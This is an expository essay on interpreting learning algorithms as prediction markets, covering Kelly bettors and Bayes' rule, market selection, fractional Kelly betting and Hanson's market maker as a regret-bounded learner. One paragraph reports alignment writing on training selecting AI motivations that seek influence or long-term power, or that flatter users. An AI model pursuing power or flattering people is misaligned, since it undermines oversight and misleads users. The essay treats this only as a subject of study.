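# Can a learning algorithm be read as a market among its hypotheses?

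## What it would mean for a learner to contain a market

Many learning algorithms keep several hypotheses at once, each a component that makes its own predictions or recommends its own actions. The learner blends these into a single output and, as data come in, gives more weight to the components that predicted well. A prediction market works similarly. Traders bet on an event, and the price settles somewhere among their opinions. Those who bet well have more money to bet on the next event, so they move the price further. Some learning rules have the same equations as a market, but for other learners, such as neural networks, it is much less clear what the comparison means.

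A learner forecasts rain from two hypotheses. Hypothesis A gives rain a probability of 0.8 every day, and hypothesis B gives it 0.4. The learner starts with a weight of 0.5 on each, so its own forecast is the average, 0.6. After it rains, the learner puts 0.67 on A and 0.33 on B, and its next forecast is 0.67. A sixth of the total weight has moved from B to A. One could call this a payment, because A bet on rain and B bet against it. Is that description correct, and does anything follow from it?

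### The basic terms, worked on the rain forecaster

In this learner, a hypothesis's weight is its influence, the share of the output that it determines. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) explain in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that influence is measured as a share because doubling every raw weight would not change any hypothesis's effect on the forecast.

Bayes' rule produced the new weights by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the outcome, then dividing by the learner's own probability for that outcome. A's new weight is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.6, or about 0.67. In general, a hypothesis i with weight wᵢ that gave the outcome probability pᵢ has new weight wᵢpᵢ / Σⱼwⱼpⱼ.

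A market needs a contract and a price. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, use a contract that pays $1 if the US unemployment rate for a given month is above 10% and nothing otherwise. A trader who cares only about expected profit and believes the probability is p will buy at any price below p and sell at any price above it. If the contract costs $0.60, for example, a trader who believes the probability is 0.8 expects to make $0.20 on each one. We can therefore read the current price as the traders' joint estimate of the probability.

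Log loss scores a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On the rainy day, A's log loss was 0.22, B's was 0.92 and the learner's was 0.51 (in natural logarithms). If the second day is dry, A's total loss rises to 1.83, because it gave dry weather a probability of 0.2. B's total is 1.43 and the learner's is 1.61. Regret is the learner's total minus that of the best single hypothesis in hindsight. Here that hypothesis is B, so the regret is 0.18. After the dry day, the weights are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B.

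A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect to do better by reporting something other than its belief. Log loss and squared error are proper, but absolute error is not. A forecaster who believes that rain has probability 0.4 and reports r expects an absolute error of 0.4(1 − r) + 0.6r, which equals 0.4 + 0.2r. This is smallest at r = 0, so the forecaster does best by reporting 0 instead of 0.4.

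The last term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If events follow the distribution p and a forecaster uses q, the divergence is Σ p ln(p/q), the forecaster's average extra log loss from not using p. Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* that, in base-2 logarithms, the divergence is the number of extra bits needed to encode messages from one distribution with a code built for another.

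Suppose rain in fact falls on 70% of days, independently of the day before. A's divergence from the truth is then 0.028 and B's is 0.184. Neither hypothesis is true, so the set is misspecified. For misspecified sets, Shalizi (2009) proved in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that, under conditions on the data and the starting weights, Bayes' rule concentrates weight on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, and that every other hypothesis loses weight exponentially, at a rate equal to its excess divergence. B's excess is 0.156 a day, so after a month of typical weather B would have about 1% of the weight.

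### Five questions for a supposed market

Anyone who calls a learner a market has to say what plays each part. Five questions settle this:

1. Who are the traders?
2. What do they trade?
3. What is their wealth?
4. What sets the price?
5. Can a trader respond to the rule that pays it?

For the rain forecaster, the natural answers are that A and B are the traders, they trade contracts on rain, weight is wealth, and the price is the wealth-weighted average of their forecasts. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that this correspondence is exact if both traders bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. However, A and B are constants, so neither can respond to anything.

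Other learners require a different assignment of market roles. *Non-Convex Market Makers* (Cotton, 2026) treats the ordinary weighted average of several measurements as a market among the data points. Each observation quotes its own value and holds capital equal to its precision, the inverse of its variance. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees with precision 2 and another that reads 23 degrees with precision 1 produce a joint quote of 21, and the calculation involves no competing hypotheses. Chen and Vaughan map the whole learner to the market maker, the mechanism that always quotes a price, and a hypothesis's weight to a price rather than to anyone's wealth.

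So "this learner is a market" is not yet a definite claim, because two people could both make it about the same algorithm and disagree about what the money is.

### Identity, conditional identity and resemblance

Once the parts have names, the claim that a learner contains a market can still vary in strength. It can mean that the learner and the market have identical equations, that their equations are identical only under stated conditions, or that the two systems merely resemble each other.

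Evolutionary biology offers a well-studied case that uses the same formula. The replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection, multiplies the frequency of each type in a population by its fitness and divides by the average fitness. This is Bayes' rule if each type is a hypothesis, its frequency is the hypothesis's weight, and its fitness is the probability the hypothesis gives to the data. Shalizi noticed the match, and Harper (2009) noticed it independently in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*.

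Every Bayesian update satisfies the replicator equation, but not every replicator process is a Bayesian update. Harper pointed out that the fitness of a type may depend on the make-up of the whole population, whereas the probability that a hypothesis gives to rain does not depend on how much weight its rivals have. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, adds that evolution matches Bayesian updating only in an infinite population under pure selection, without mutation. No real population fully meets these conditions.

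The result of Beygelzimer and colleagues assumes that traders stake the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, and that they take the price as given, ignoring their own effect on it. If they stake only a fraction of that amount, the price no longer follows Bayes' rule on their original beliefs.

How much we can infer depends on which claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) contrasts two cases. The equations for an ideal fluid match those for a twisted solid, so an engineer can measure water in a system of pipes and deduce the stresses in a planned structure, within the limits of the idealisation. In 1785, Thomas Reid concluded that other planets might be inhabited because they resemble Earth in several ways (they orbit the sun, they rotate, some have moons), but these similarities are only a reason to take the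 idea seriously.

A loose resemblance can also mislead for a long time. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the lines of atomic spectra for the patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory later explained the lines differently. A researcher who looks for traders inside a neural network based only on a resemblance runs the same risk.

### What an identity adds

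If the equations are identical, the market description gives the same predictions as the ordinary one. For example, the rain forecaster's probability for the third day is 0.56 whether it is calculated by updating beliefs or by settling bets.

The formula also can't show that a learner is "really" a market, because it fits too many things. Iacovacci describes the replicator equation as a general form of proportional growth with normalisation, which many systems share without doing any inference. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) adds another reading, in which a player's mix of strategies is a prior over hypotheses and a strategy's excess fitness is the rate at which evidence for it accumulates. Frank raises a related doubt about universal expressions for fitness, arguing that they apply to every population because they leave out what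 any particular population is adapting to.

What an identity does carry across is theorems. The regret bound of Beygelzimer and colleagues is a good example, because in market terms the proof takes three lines. Bets only move money around, so total wealth stays at 1. Write L for the market's total log loss and Lᵢ for that of trader i, who started with wealth wᵢ. Multiplying out the updates gives trader i a current wealth of wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). For B after two days this is 0.5 × e^0.18, which is the 0.6 found earlier. No trader can hold more than all the money there is, so this quantity is at most 1, and rearranging gives

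L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

The rain forecaster can therefore never trail the better of its two hypotheses by more than ln 2 (about 0.69), however many days it runs and even if an adversary picks the weather. Learning theorists had already proved this bound without a market, but the market version makes it clear where the bound comes from.

Results can also transfer in the other direction. Chen and Vaughan describe how a known regret bound for a learning algorithm limits how much one widely used market maker can lose, and how that limit in turn implies the regret bound.

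An identity may also help someone find a theorem. Shalizi reports reaching the convergence results through the analogy with natural selection, and only then writing them up in the usual language of statistics. This helps the mathematician, but we learn nothing new from it about what the learner will do.

### Fixed and strategic hypotheses

The market reading might also add incentives. According to Cotton, a statistical procedure specifies how to combine information if the sources supply it honestly, while a market performs the same computation with self-interested sources. This difference matters only if the sources could have behaved otherwise.

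In most learning theory, hypotheses have no agency. The standard model of learning from expert advice uses "expert" to mean a hypothesis whose forecasts the learner weighs. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) says this model ["instills no agency in the experts"] and changes it so that each expert forms a private belief, then chooses what to report with the aim of gaining weight.

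The first example uses a rule that cuts an expert's weight in proportion to its absolute error. One expert believes the event has probability 0.49, another is certain it will happen, and each reports whatever maximises its expected weight. The first reports 0 and the second reports 1. Together, their beliefs clearly favour the event, but the learner receives evenly split reports. The rule is not incentive-compatible, meaning that an expert does not always maximise its expected weight by reporting what it believes.

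A fixed hypothesis makes the same predictions whatever the update rule is, and the data only select for or against it. A strategic hypothesis has some model of the update rule and acts to gain under that rule. The bettors studied by Beygelzimer and colleagues are much closer to the fixed kind. Their stakes depend on the price, but in the basic simulations their beliefs never change, and the price moves only because money passes from inaccurate bettors to accurate ones.

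The two kinds are easy to confuse. Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100, and the learner ranks hypotheses by total absolute error. A hypothesis that forecasts 0.4 every day has a total error of 48, while one that forecasts 0 every day has a total error of 40 and ranks higher. From outside, this looks like the expert who shaded its report to gain weight. But the constant 0 has no belief to misreport and no knowledge of the rule, so the fault lies in the rule and "manipulation" is the wrong word.

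*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would switch to a different policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, its thermostat would carry on as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, according to the paper, a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning generally fails the test, while the training process passes. Selection can likewise fit a hypothesis very closely to the rule that rewards it, even if the hypothesis contains no model of that rule.

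Writers on AI alignment make a similar distinction when they ask which motivations training will produce. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* estimates how strongly training selects a "cognitive pattern" from the actions the pattern would choose and how much those actions cause it to have influence once the system is in use. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, separates patterns that aim at such influence, for its own sake or as a means to long-term power, from "kludges", which pursue a mix of proxies that training happened to reward, such as flattering the user. Because the best-selected patterns of every kind motivate the same behaviour, as the post notes, we can't tell the kinds apart by how much influence they gained.

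Changing the scoring rule might distinguish a strategic forecaster from a fixed hypothesis. If the rain example switches from absolute error to log loss and the change is announced, a strategic forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 will now report 0.4 instead of 0. The hypothesis that always forecasts 0 will still forecast 0, so its loss will be infinite on the first rainy day.

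## A Bayesian mixture as a market of bettors

In the rain example, the weights of two hypotheses changed exactly as the wealth of two bettors would. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of hypotheses, provided each bettor stakes the fraction of its wealth that J. L. Kelly worked out in 1956.

### The Kelly stake

Suppose a contract costs m and pays 1 if an event happens. A bettor believes the event has probability p, which is higher than m. It would maximise its expected profit by staking everything, but then a single loss would ruin it. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth instead. If it stakes a fraction f, its wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/m when the event happens and by 1 − f when it doesn't, so it picks the f that maximises

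p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = (p − m)/(1 − m). If p is below m, the bettor buys contracts that pay 1 if the event does not happen. These cost 1 − m each, and the same calculation gives a stake of (m − p)/m.

The logarithm is used because winnings compound. Wealth after many bets is a product of factors, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. Over an endless series of bets, a Kelly bettor will, with probability 1, end up richer than an otherwise identical bettor who stakes differently.

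### From stakes to Bayes' rule

Three bettors believe that an event has probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, and each starts with a third of a total wealth of 1. At a price of 0.50, the 0.8 bettor stakes 60% of its wealth, or 0.2, on "yes" and gets 0.4 contracts. The 0.2 bettor stakes the same amount on "no" and also gets 0.4 contracts. The 0.5 bettor doesn't bet because the price equals its probability. Every "yes" contract has a matching "no" contract, so the market clears.

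If the event happens, the 0.8 bettor loses nothing and gains 0.2, which leaves it with 0.533. The 0.2 bettor falls to 0.133. The new price is 0.62. Here are the bets and the wealth if the next outcome is "no":

| Belief | Starting wealth | First bet (price 0.50) | Wealth after "yes" | Second bet (price 0.62) | Wealth after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.200 on "no" | 0.133 | 0.090 on "no" | 0.281 |
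| 0.5 | 0.333 | none | 0.333 | 0.065 on "no" | 0.439 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.200 on "yes" | 0.533 | 0.253 on "yes" | 0.281 |

The 0.5 bettor enters the market in the second round because the price has moved away from 0.5. Its belief has not changed.

The general case takes only a little algebra. By the Kelly formula, bettor i holds wᵢ(pᵢ − m)/(m(1 − m)) "yes" contracts, where a negative number means "no" contracts. The market clears when these holdings sum to zero. Since total wealth is 1, that happens at

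m = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

the wealth-weighted average of the beliefs. If the event happens, each "yes" contract earns 1 − m, and bettor i's wealth becomes wᵢpᵢ/m. If it doesn't, each contract loses m, and the bettor's wealth becomes wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m). Both formulas are Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of weight.

An even simpler description of a Kelly bettor is that it spends all its money, dividing it among the outcomes in proportion to its beliefs. One "yes" and one "no" contract together cost 1 and always pay 1, so holding a pair is the same as holding cash. The 0.8 bettor could therefore put 80% of its money on "yes" and 20% on "no", and it would still have 0.533 after a "yes". Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, call this betting one's beliefs. The rule works for any number of outcomes, and the split doesn't depend on the price.

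This affects whether a component could manipulate the rest. A bettor that follows the rule decides only its forecast. The proof assumes that bettors ignore their own effect on the price. A rich bettor who accounted for that effect might bet a little less than the rule prescribes, but a fixed hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture can't do this.

### The regret bound and a simulated market

The regret bound from the rain example, L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ), holds for this market too, because its proof uses only the payout formula and the fact that total wealth stays at 1.

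In the table, the market's loss over the two rounds is 1.66 and the 0.5 bettor's is 1.39. The difference of 0.27 is well under the limit of ln 3, or 1.10. The limit grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. For a market of a million bettors with equal starting wealth, the total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most 13.8, however many rounds are played.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The event's true probability was 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened so far. After 15 rounds, 10 of them "yes", bettors with beliefs near 2/3 held the most wealth. The whole distribution of wealth matched the distribution of belief of a single Bayesian who started with every probability equally likely and saw the same 15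 outcomes.

### Other attitudes to risk give other mixtures

The identity depends on logarithmic utility. Storkey (2011), in *Machine Learning Markets*, worked out what happens to the price if traders value money differently.

A trader with linear utility and no ability to borrow stakes all its wealth on the outcome it thinks most underpriced. Its bet depends on whether its probability is above or below the price, but not on how far. A hypothesis that bets this way loses all its weight the first time it backs the wrong outcome.

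With exponential utility, −exp(−W), a trader's choices don't depend on its wealth W, so wealth has no influence on the price. If all traders share this utility, the price is a geometric average of their beliefs, with equal weight on each trader, rescaled to sum to 1. Such a market still has traders, contracts and a price, but a hypothesis gains no influence over the price when its bets succeed.

In *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012) studied traders with isoelastic utility, who stake amounts proportional to their wealth. The parameter η measures a trader's aversion to risk, and a trader with η = 1 is a Kelly bettor. If all traders have the same η, the price of outcome k is (Σ VᵢPᵢ(k)^(1/η))^η, where Pᵢ(k) is trader i's probability for k and Vᵢ depends on the traders' wealth. When η is above 1, this price gives more probability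 to outcomes on which the traders agree than an ordinary average does.

Wealth still follows Bayes' rule in these markets, but with adjusted beliefs. In the three-bettor market with η = 2, the 0.8 bettor's caution pulls its effective belief towards the price, so in the first round it behaves like a Kelly bettor who believes 0.667. After a "yes" it has 0.444 instead of 0.533.

Storkey and colleagues also showed that splitting a trader into two identical ones, each with half the wealth, leaves the price unchanged. So when we talk about hypotheses inside a learner, we don't have to decide whether two components that always agree are one hypothesis or two. Exponential utility lacks this property. Splitting the 0.8 bettor in two in that market raises the price from 0.50 to 0.59.

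The choice of utility also affected accuracy in practice. Storkey and colleagues made each of the 20 trees in a random forest a trader. A random forest is a classifier that averages many decision trees. A market with varied values of η, all above 1, gave better probabilities than the ordinary forest on all seven datasets they tried. It also beat a market of Kelly bettors. On the largest dataset, a letter-recognition task, changing the utility helped more than letting wealth move between the trees. The trees there were about equally good, and the researchers found that wealth transfers helped more when some traders were poor forecasters.

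### Which bettor ends up with the influence

If Kelly bettors have fixed beliefs and outcomes are independent draws from a true distribution q, the log of the ratio of two bettors' wealth grows each round, on average, by the difference between their KL divergences from q. The bettor with the smallest divergence ends up with all the money. This is Shalizi's convergence result in the simple case of independent outcomes, and economists call it market selection.

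Suppose the event in the three-bettor market has a true probability of 0.6. The 0.5 bettor's divergence is 0.020, the 0.8 bettor's is 0.105 and the 0.2 bettor's is 0.382. After 100 typical rounds, the 0.8 bettor has about one five-thousandth of the 0.5 bettor's wealth, and the price is almost exactly 0.5. The price would be the correct 0.6 if the 0.5 bettor held two-thirds of the money and the 0.8 bettor held the rest, but that division doesn't last.

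A bettor whose probability is further from the truth can still win. If the true probability is 0.2, a bettor who believes 0.32 beats one who believes 0.1, even though 0.1 is closer to 0.2. The bettor at 0.1 has a large log loss each time the event happens, so its divergence from the true probability is 0.044, against 0.036 for the bettor at 0.32.

In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) reach the same conclusion for an economy of traders with logarithmic utility and equal patience. They write that "the market is a Bayesian learner" and conclude that if every trader is wrong, prices converge to the least wrong trader's belief and stay there, so selection can't make the market more accurate than that trader.

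The market behaves differently when two bettors tie, meaning that their beliefs are equally far from the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the only two bettors believe that heads has probability 0.2 and 0.8. Each belief has a divergence of 0.223 from the truth. Each head multiplies the ratio of the 0.8 bettor's wealth to the other's by 4, and each tail divides it by 4. The ratio therefore depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which is a random walk. A lead of three heads gives the 0.8 bettor 98% of the money, and after 100 flips either heads or tails typically leads by about ten. Blume and Easley proved that in a tie like this each bettor holds nearly all the money for a positive fraction of the time, and that the price keeps returning close to each belief without settling.

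The regret bound holds throughout, but it guarantees little here. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the market's total log loss is 91.6, the same as each bettor's, so its regret is zero, even though forecasting 0.5 every time would have given a loss of only 69.3.

### Paying out case by case or over the whole batch

The swings come from settling the bets after every flip. Storkey and colleagues compared this with a market in which traders divide their wealth equally among all the cases in a dataset, place every bet at once, and collect their winnings only at the end. The traders then repeat the process with their new wealth.

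For the fair coin, suppose half the flips in the dataset are heads and the 0.8 bettor starts with 90% of the money. The price is 0.74 for every flip in the first pass. The 0.8 bettor gains on heads but loses more on tails, so it has 83% of the money after the first pass and 75% after the second. Its share keeps falling towards one half, where the price is 0.5 and neither bettor gains from the other.

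Storkey and colleagues showed that this batch update is the standard update for fitting mixture proportions. Wealth therefore means something different under each payout rule. If bets settle case by case, a bettor's wealth is the probability that its hypothesis is the true one, given the starting weights, which suits a problem where one hypothesis is right. If bets settle over the batch, wealth is the share that the hypothesis should have in the best blend, which is more useful when all the hypotheses are wrong but their errors might cancel.

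Both versions have the same traders, beliefs, contracts and pricing rule. To predict which hypotheses gain influence, we also need to know when the learner settles the bets.

### Bettors who partly trust the price

Many real gamblers stake only a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount, which is called fractional Kelly betting. People usually defend it as a way to reduce risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that it is also identical to full Kelly betting with the belief λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the bettor's own belief and m is the price. Giving the price some weight is often sensible. In an online forecasting contest they mention, the plain average of all the entries beat 99.7% of the participants.

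If everyone in the three-bettor market stakes half the Kelly amount, the first price is still 0.50, but after a "yes" it rises only to 0.56. If the fraction λ of the Kelly amount differs between bettors, each bettor's influence on the price is proportional to λᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ is the bettor's wealth. A rich bettor who stakes a small fraction may therefore move the price no more than a poor bettor who stakes a large one.

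With 100 bettors and λ = 0.2, the simulated price now closely followed a discounted frequency of the event instead of the overall frequency. Each round counted for 4% less than the round after it, so an observation lost half its weight in about 17 rounds. The price kept moving long after the overall frequency had settled near 0.5. Money also stayed more evenly spread among the bettors than it would have under Bayes' rule.

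This changes which traders survive. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2020) gives the example of a fair coin and two traders who believe that heads has probability 0.4 and 0.7. With full Kelly stakes, the 0.4 trader ends up with all the money. Suppose instead that λ is 0.2 and the 0.4 trader has nearly all the money, so the price is close to 0.4. The other trader then bets as if it believed 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46, which is closer to the truth than 0.4, so it starts to win money back. The same happens in reverse if the 0.7 trader becomes too rich. Neither trader can take over, and most of the time the price is more accurate than either belief.

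In this example, both traders survive as long as the 0.7 trader's λ is below two-thirds. Dindo and Massari proved that as λ shrinks to zero, the price becomes as accurate as the true probability, provided that probability lies within the range of the traders' beliefs. If all the traders err in the same direction, no blend of their beliefs is more accurate than the best single belief. With a very small λ, the price may also take a long time to become that accurate.

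How accurate the price is depends on how we measure it. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) studied traders who risk only a small part of their wealth, and their simulations suggested that the average price equals the true probability. In *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Bottazzi and Giachini (2016) repeated the experiment with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8, λ = 0.01 and a million runs for each of several true probabilities. For many of those probabilities, the average price erred toward the belief of the trader with the smaller divergence from the truth. Bottazzi and Giachini argue that the earlier study missed this because successive prices are strongly correlated, which made its confidence intervals too wide.

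The error vanishes as λ goes to zero, as Kets and colleagues had conjectured. But Bottazzi and Giachini point out that a λ of 0.01 implies far more caution than people show in experiments. At the fractions gamblers use, a half or a quarter, the error is much larger. In one of their examples, the true probability is 0.2, the beliefs are 0.1 and 0.32, and λ is 0.96. The average price is 0.319, which is further from the truth than the belief of 0.1. Measured by KL divergence, though, the average price is always closer to the truth than either belief when both traders survive.

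The objection about realism matters little to someone designing a learner, who can set λ to any value. A more worrying result from Bottazzi and Giachini is that if one of two traders replaces its own belief each round with the last price, the price moves steadily towards the other trader's belief, even if the imitator's initial belief was exactly correct. Blending with the price helps only while each hypothesis's bets still depend partly on its own predictions.

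### When the best forecaster does not win

Economists have found several other conditions under which accuracy does not decide who survives. In the simplest, traders save at different rates. In *The Market Organism*, traders consume part of their wealth each period, and a trader's long-run survival depends on the logarithm of its discount factor (with logarithmic utility, the fraction of its wealth it reinvests) minus its divergence from the truth. In the rain example, rain falls on 70% of days and A is much more accurate than B. If A reinvested 80% of its wealth each day and B reinvested 95%, B would still end up with all the money.

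Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that only beliefs and discount factors determine which traders survive in complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome. Attitudes to risk don't affect survival there because these traders plan their consumption over the whole future, unlike the bettors above, who decide one round at a time. The result can fail in incomplete markets. In one of their examples, an overoptimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate. Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, add that selection can also fail if consumption grows too quickly or if discount factors and beliefs are correlated. According to *Market selection in large economies* (2019), attitudes to risk matter again when there are very many tiny traders, because these attitudes affect how much each trader saves.

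A Bayesian mixture has no consumption, so none of these exceptions applies to it directly. They are still a reason to check whether something besides prediction changes a component's influence in any other learner described as a market, such as a penalty that shrinks some components faster than others. If so, the most accurate component may lose.

The results of Easley and colleagues apply more directly because the traders they study are whole learners. One trader might be a Bayesian with a short list of hypotheses, and another might be a no-regret learner, whose average regret shrinks to zero whatever happens. Easley and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed division of wealth across outcomes in hindsight, which is a harder standard than the best hypothesis on a list. With that definition, the logarithm of the ratio between two traders' wealth equals the difference between their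 regrets, plus a constant for their starting wealth. A trader therefore survives only if its regret stays no more than a fixed amount above every competitor's.

A no-regret learner whose regret grows only logarithmically with time still loses everything to a Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the truth, because the Bayesian's expected regret stops growing. Even a Bayesian whose list includes every probability between 0 and 1 loses to one with a short list that includes the truth. For a yes/no event, the share of wealth held by the Bayesian with the longer list falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

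The result reverses if the truth is not among the Bayesian's hypotheses. A Bayesian whose only hypotheses for the fair coin are 0.2 and 0.8 loses about 0.223 per flip relative to a forecast of 0.5, and any no-regret learner will drive it out of the market. Easley and colleagues proved that this happens however small the error in the hypotheses, although a smaller error takes longer to matter. They also studied a Bayesian that has the correct hypothesis on its list but makes tiny random errors in how it weighs old beliefs against new data. It never converges, and a learner that does converge will drive it out too. Predictions about exact Bayesian learners therefore may not hold for learners that only approximate Bayes' rule.

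A mixture can forecast badly long after the world changes, even if its list includes the right hypothesis for each period. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time for 1,000 flips, then 20% of the time, and the two hypotheses are 0.8 and 0.2. When the change comes, the 0.2 hypothesis typically has less than 10⁻³⁶⁰ of the weight. It needs about another 1,000 flips to recover, and for nearly all of that time the mixture forecasts 0.8. This doesn't violate the original regret bound, because the two hypotheses do about equally well over the full 2,000 flips.

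Easley and colleagues propose two repairs. The first adds a small correction to Bayes' rule. A wrong hypothesis still loses weight exponentially fast at first, but the correction keeps it from being ruled out completely, so it can recover if it becomes accurate later. The corrected learner's regret stays constant if nothing changes and grows only logarithmically if the world shifts between hypotheses on the list. The second repair runs a no-regret learner alongside the Bayesian and switches to it if the Bayesian falls too far behind, which protects against large losses when the list doesn't contain the truth. The threshold for switching is hard to choose, because a Bayesian with the right list will sometimes fall behind by bad luck.

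## A market maker as an online learning algorithm

Kelly bettors trade with each other, so one can buy only if another is willing to sell. A market maker removes this restriction by always quoting a price and taking the other side of every trade. Chen and Vaughan proved that a standard market maker is also a learning algorithm with low regret, as long as its possible loss is bounded and its prices don't change too quickly. The hypotheses, which were the traders in the Kelly market, are the contracts in this result.

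### Hanson's logarithmic market maker

The economist Robin Hanson designed a popular market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule. It offers one contract for each of N possible outcomes, and a contract on outcome i pays 1 if i happens. If traders hold qᵢ contracts on each outcome i, the market maker computes

C(q) = b ln Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b).

A trade that changes the holdings from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q), so C keeps a running total of the money traders have paid in. The price of a very small purchase of contract i is the slope of C in that direction:

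pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b).

This is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. The constant b sets the market's liquidity. If b is large, only a large trade will move the price much.

Suppose b is 10 and the outcomes are "rain" and "no rain", both starting at a price of 0.50. A trader who believes that rain has probability 0.8 buys 13.9 "rain" contracts for 9.16, which raises the price to 0.80. The trader gains 4.70 if it rains and loses the 9.16 if it doesn't. In general, a trader who moves the price of the actual outcome from p to p′ earns b ln(p′/p), which is b times the reduction in the market's log loss. Log loss is proper, so a trader who wants the highest expected profit, has enough money and trades only once does best by moving the price to its own belief.

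The same formula limits what the market maker can lose. The traders' profits add up to b ln(final price / starting price) for the outcome that happens. The starting price is 1/N and the final price is at most 1, so the market maker never loses more than b ln N, however many people trade. In the rain example, the limit is 6.93.

### Trades as losses and prices as weights

Chen and Vaughan consider a learner with N hypotheses. In each round, every hypothesis receives a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner's own loss is the weighted average. To run this learner as a market, list one contract per hypothesis. When hypothesis i has a loss of ℓᵢ, simulate a sale of εℓᵢ contracts on i to the market maker, where ε is a constant. The prices are the learner's weights. Once the hypotheses have total losses of Lᵢ, the logarithmic market maker gives

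wᵢ = exp(−εLᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(−εLⱼ/b).

This is Weighted Majority, a standard learning algorithm that uses multiplicative updates. Its learning rate, which controls how far the weights move for a given loss, is ε/b. If ε is 1, the rate is 1/b, so a more liquid market learns more slowly.

The rain forecaster from the start also fits this description, where b and ε are both 1 and the loss is log loss. On the rainy day, the simulated trader sells 0.22 contracts on hypothesis A and 0.92 on hypothesis B. The price of A rises from 0.50 to 0.67, exactly as under Bayes' rule.

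The same learner therefore has two market descriptions:

| Part of the learner | Market of Kelly bettors | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Trader | Contract |
| Weight | Trader's wealth | Contract's price |
| One day's weather | Settles the bets | Is a trade |
| Reason regret has a limit | Total wealth is fixed | The market maker's loss has a limit |

The second description doesn't require traders to have incentives. The trades are the data, and the proof holds for any sequence of trades, including one that an adversary chooses. A contract can't respond to its price, so a hypothesis can't manipulate the others, and only someone who controls the data could.

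### Where the regret bound comes from

The proof bounds the market maker's loss if the contract on the best hypothesis pays out at the end. Let L be the learner's total loss and L* the best hypothesis's. The market maker has bought εL* contracts on that hypothesis, so it receives εL*. It has paid about εL for all its contracts, because the prices are the learner's weights. Its loss is therefore about ε(L − L*), or ε times the regret, and can't exceed b ln N.

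The payment is only "about" εL because the price falls while the market maker buys. Chen and Vaughan show that, for the logarithmic market maker, this slippage is at most ε²/b per round. Over T rounds with learning rate η = ε/b, this gives

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT.

The first term is large when the learning rate η is low, and the second is large when η is high. The bound is smallest at η = √(ln N / T), where it equals 2√(T ln N). For 10 hypotheses and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 96, or about 0.1 per round. For 100,000 rounds, it is 960, or about 0.01 per round.

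The bound for a Bayesian mixture was much better, at ln N for any number of rounds, and slippage explains the difference. On the rainy day, the trader's sale would have brought in 0.57 at the opening prices, which is the average of the two hypotheses' log losses. The trader actually received 0.51, which is the log loss of the mixture's forecast. In general, with log loss and b = ε = 1, the market maker pays out exactly the mixture's log loss in each round. If we score the learner by that loss, we no longer have to account for slippage, and the limit on the market maker's loss gives the Bayesian bound directly.

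Nueve and Waggoner (2025) prove a more general version in *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets*. If a learner adjusts its weights continuously as each loss arrives, instead of once per round, its regret matches the market maker's worst-case loss for any standard convex cost function.

### Cost functions as regularisers

Other cost functions give other learners. Any convex cost function of the kind Chen and Vaughan study can be written as

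C(q) = max over p of [Σ pᵢqᵢ − R(p)],

where p ranges over probability distributions and R is a convex penalty. The p that achieves the maximum is the list of prices. Substituting −εLᵢ for qᵢ shows that the learner's weights minimise

Σ wᵢLᵢ + R(w)/ε.

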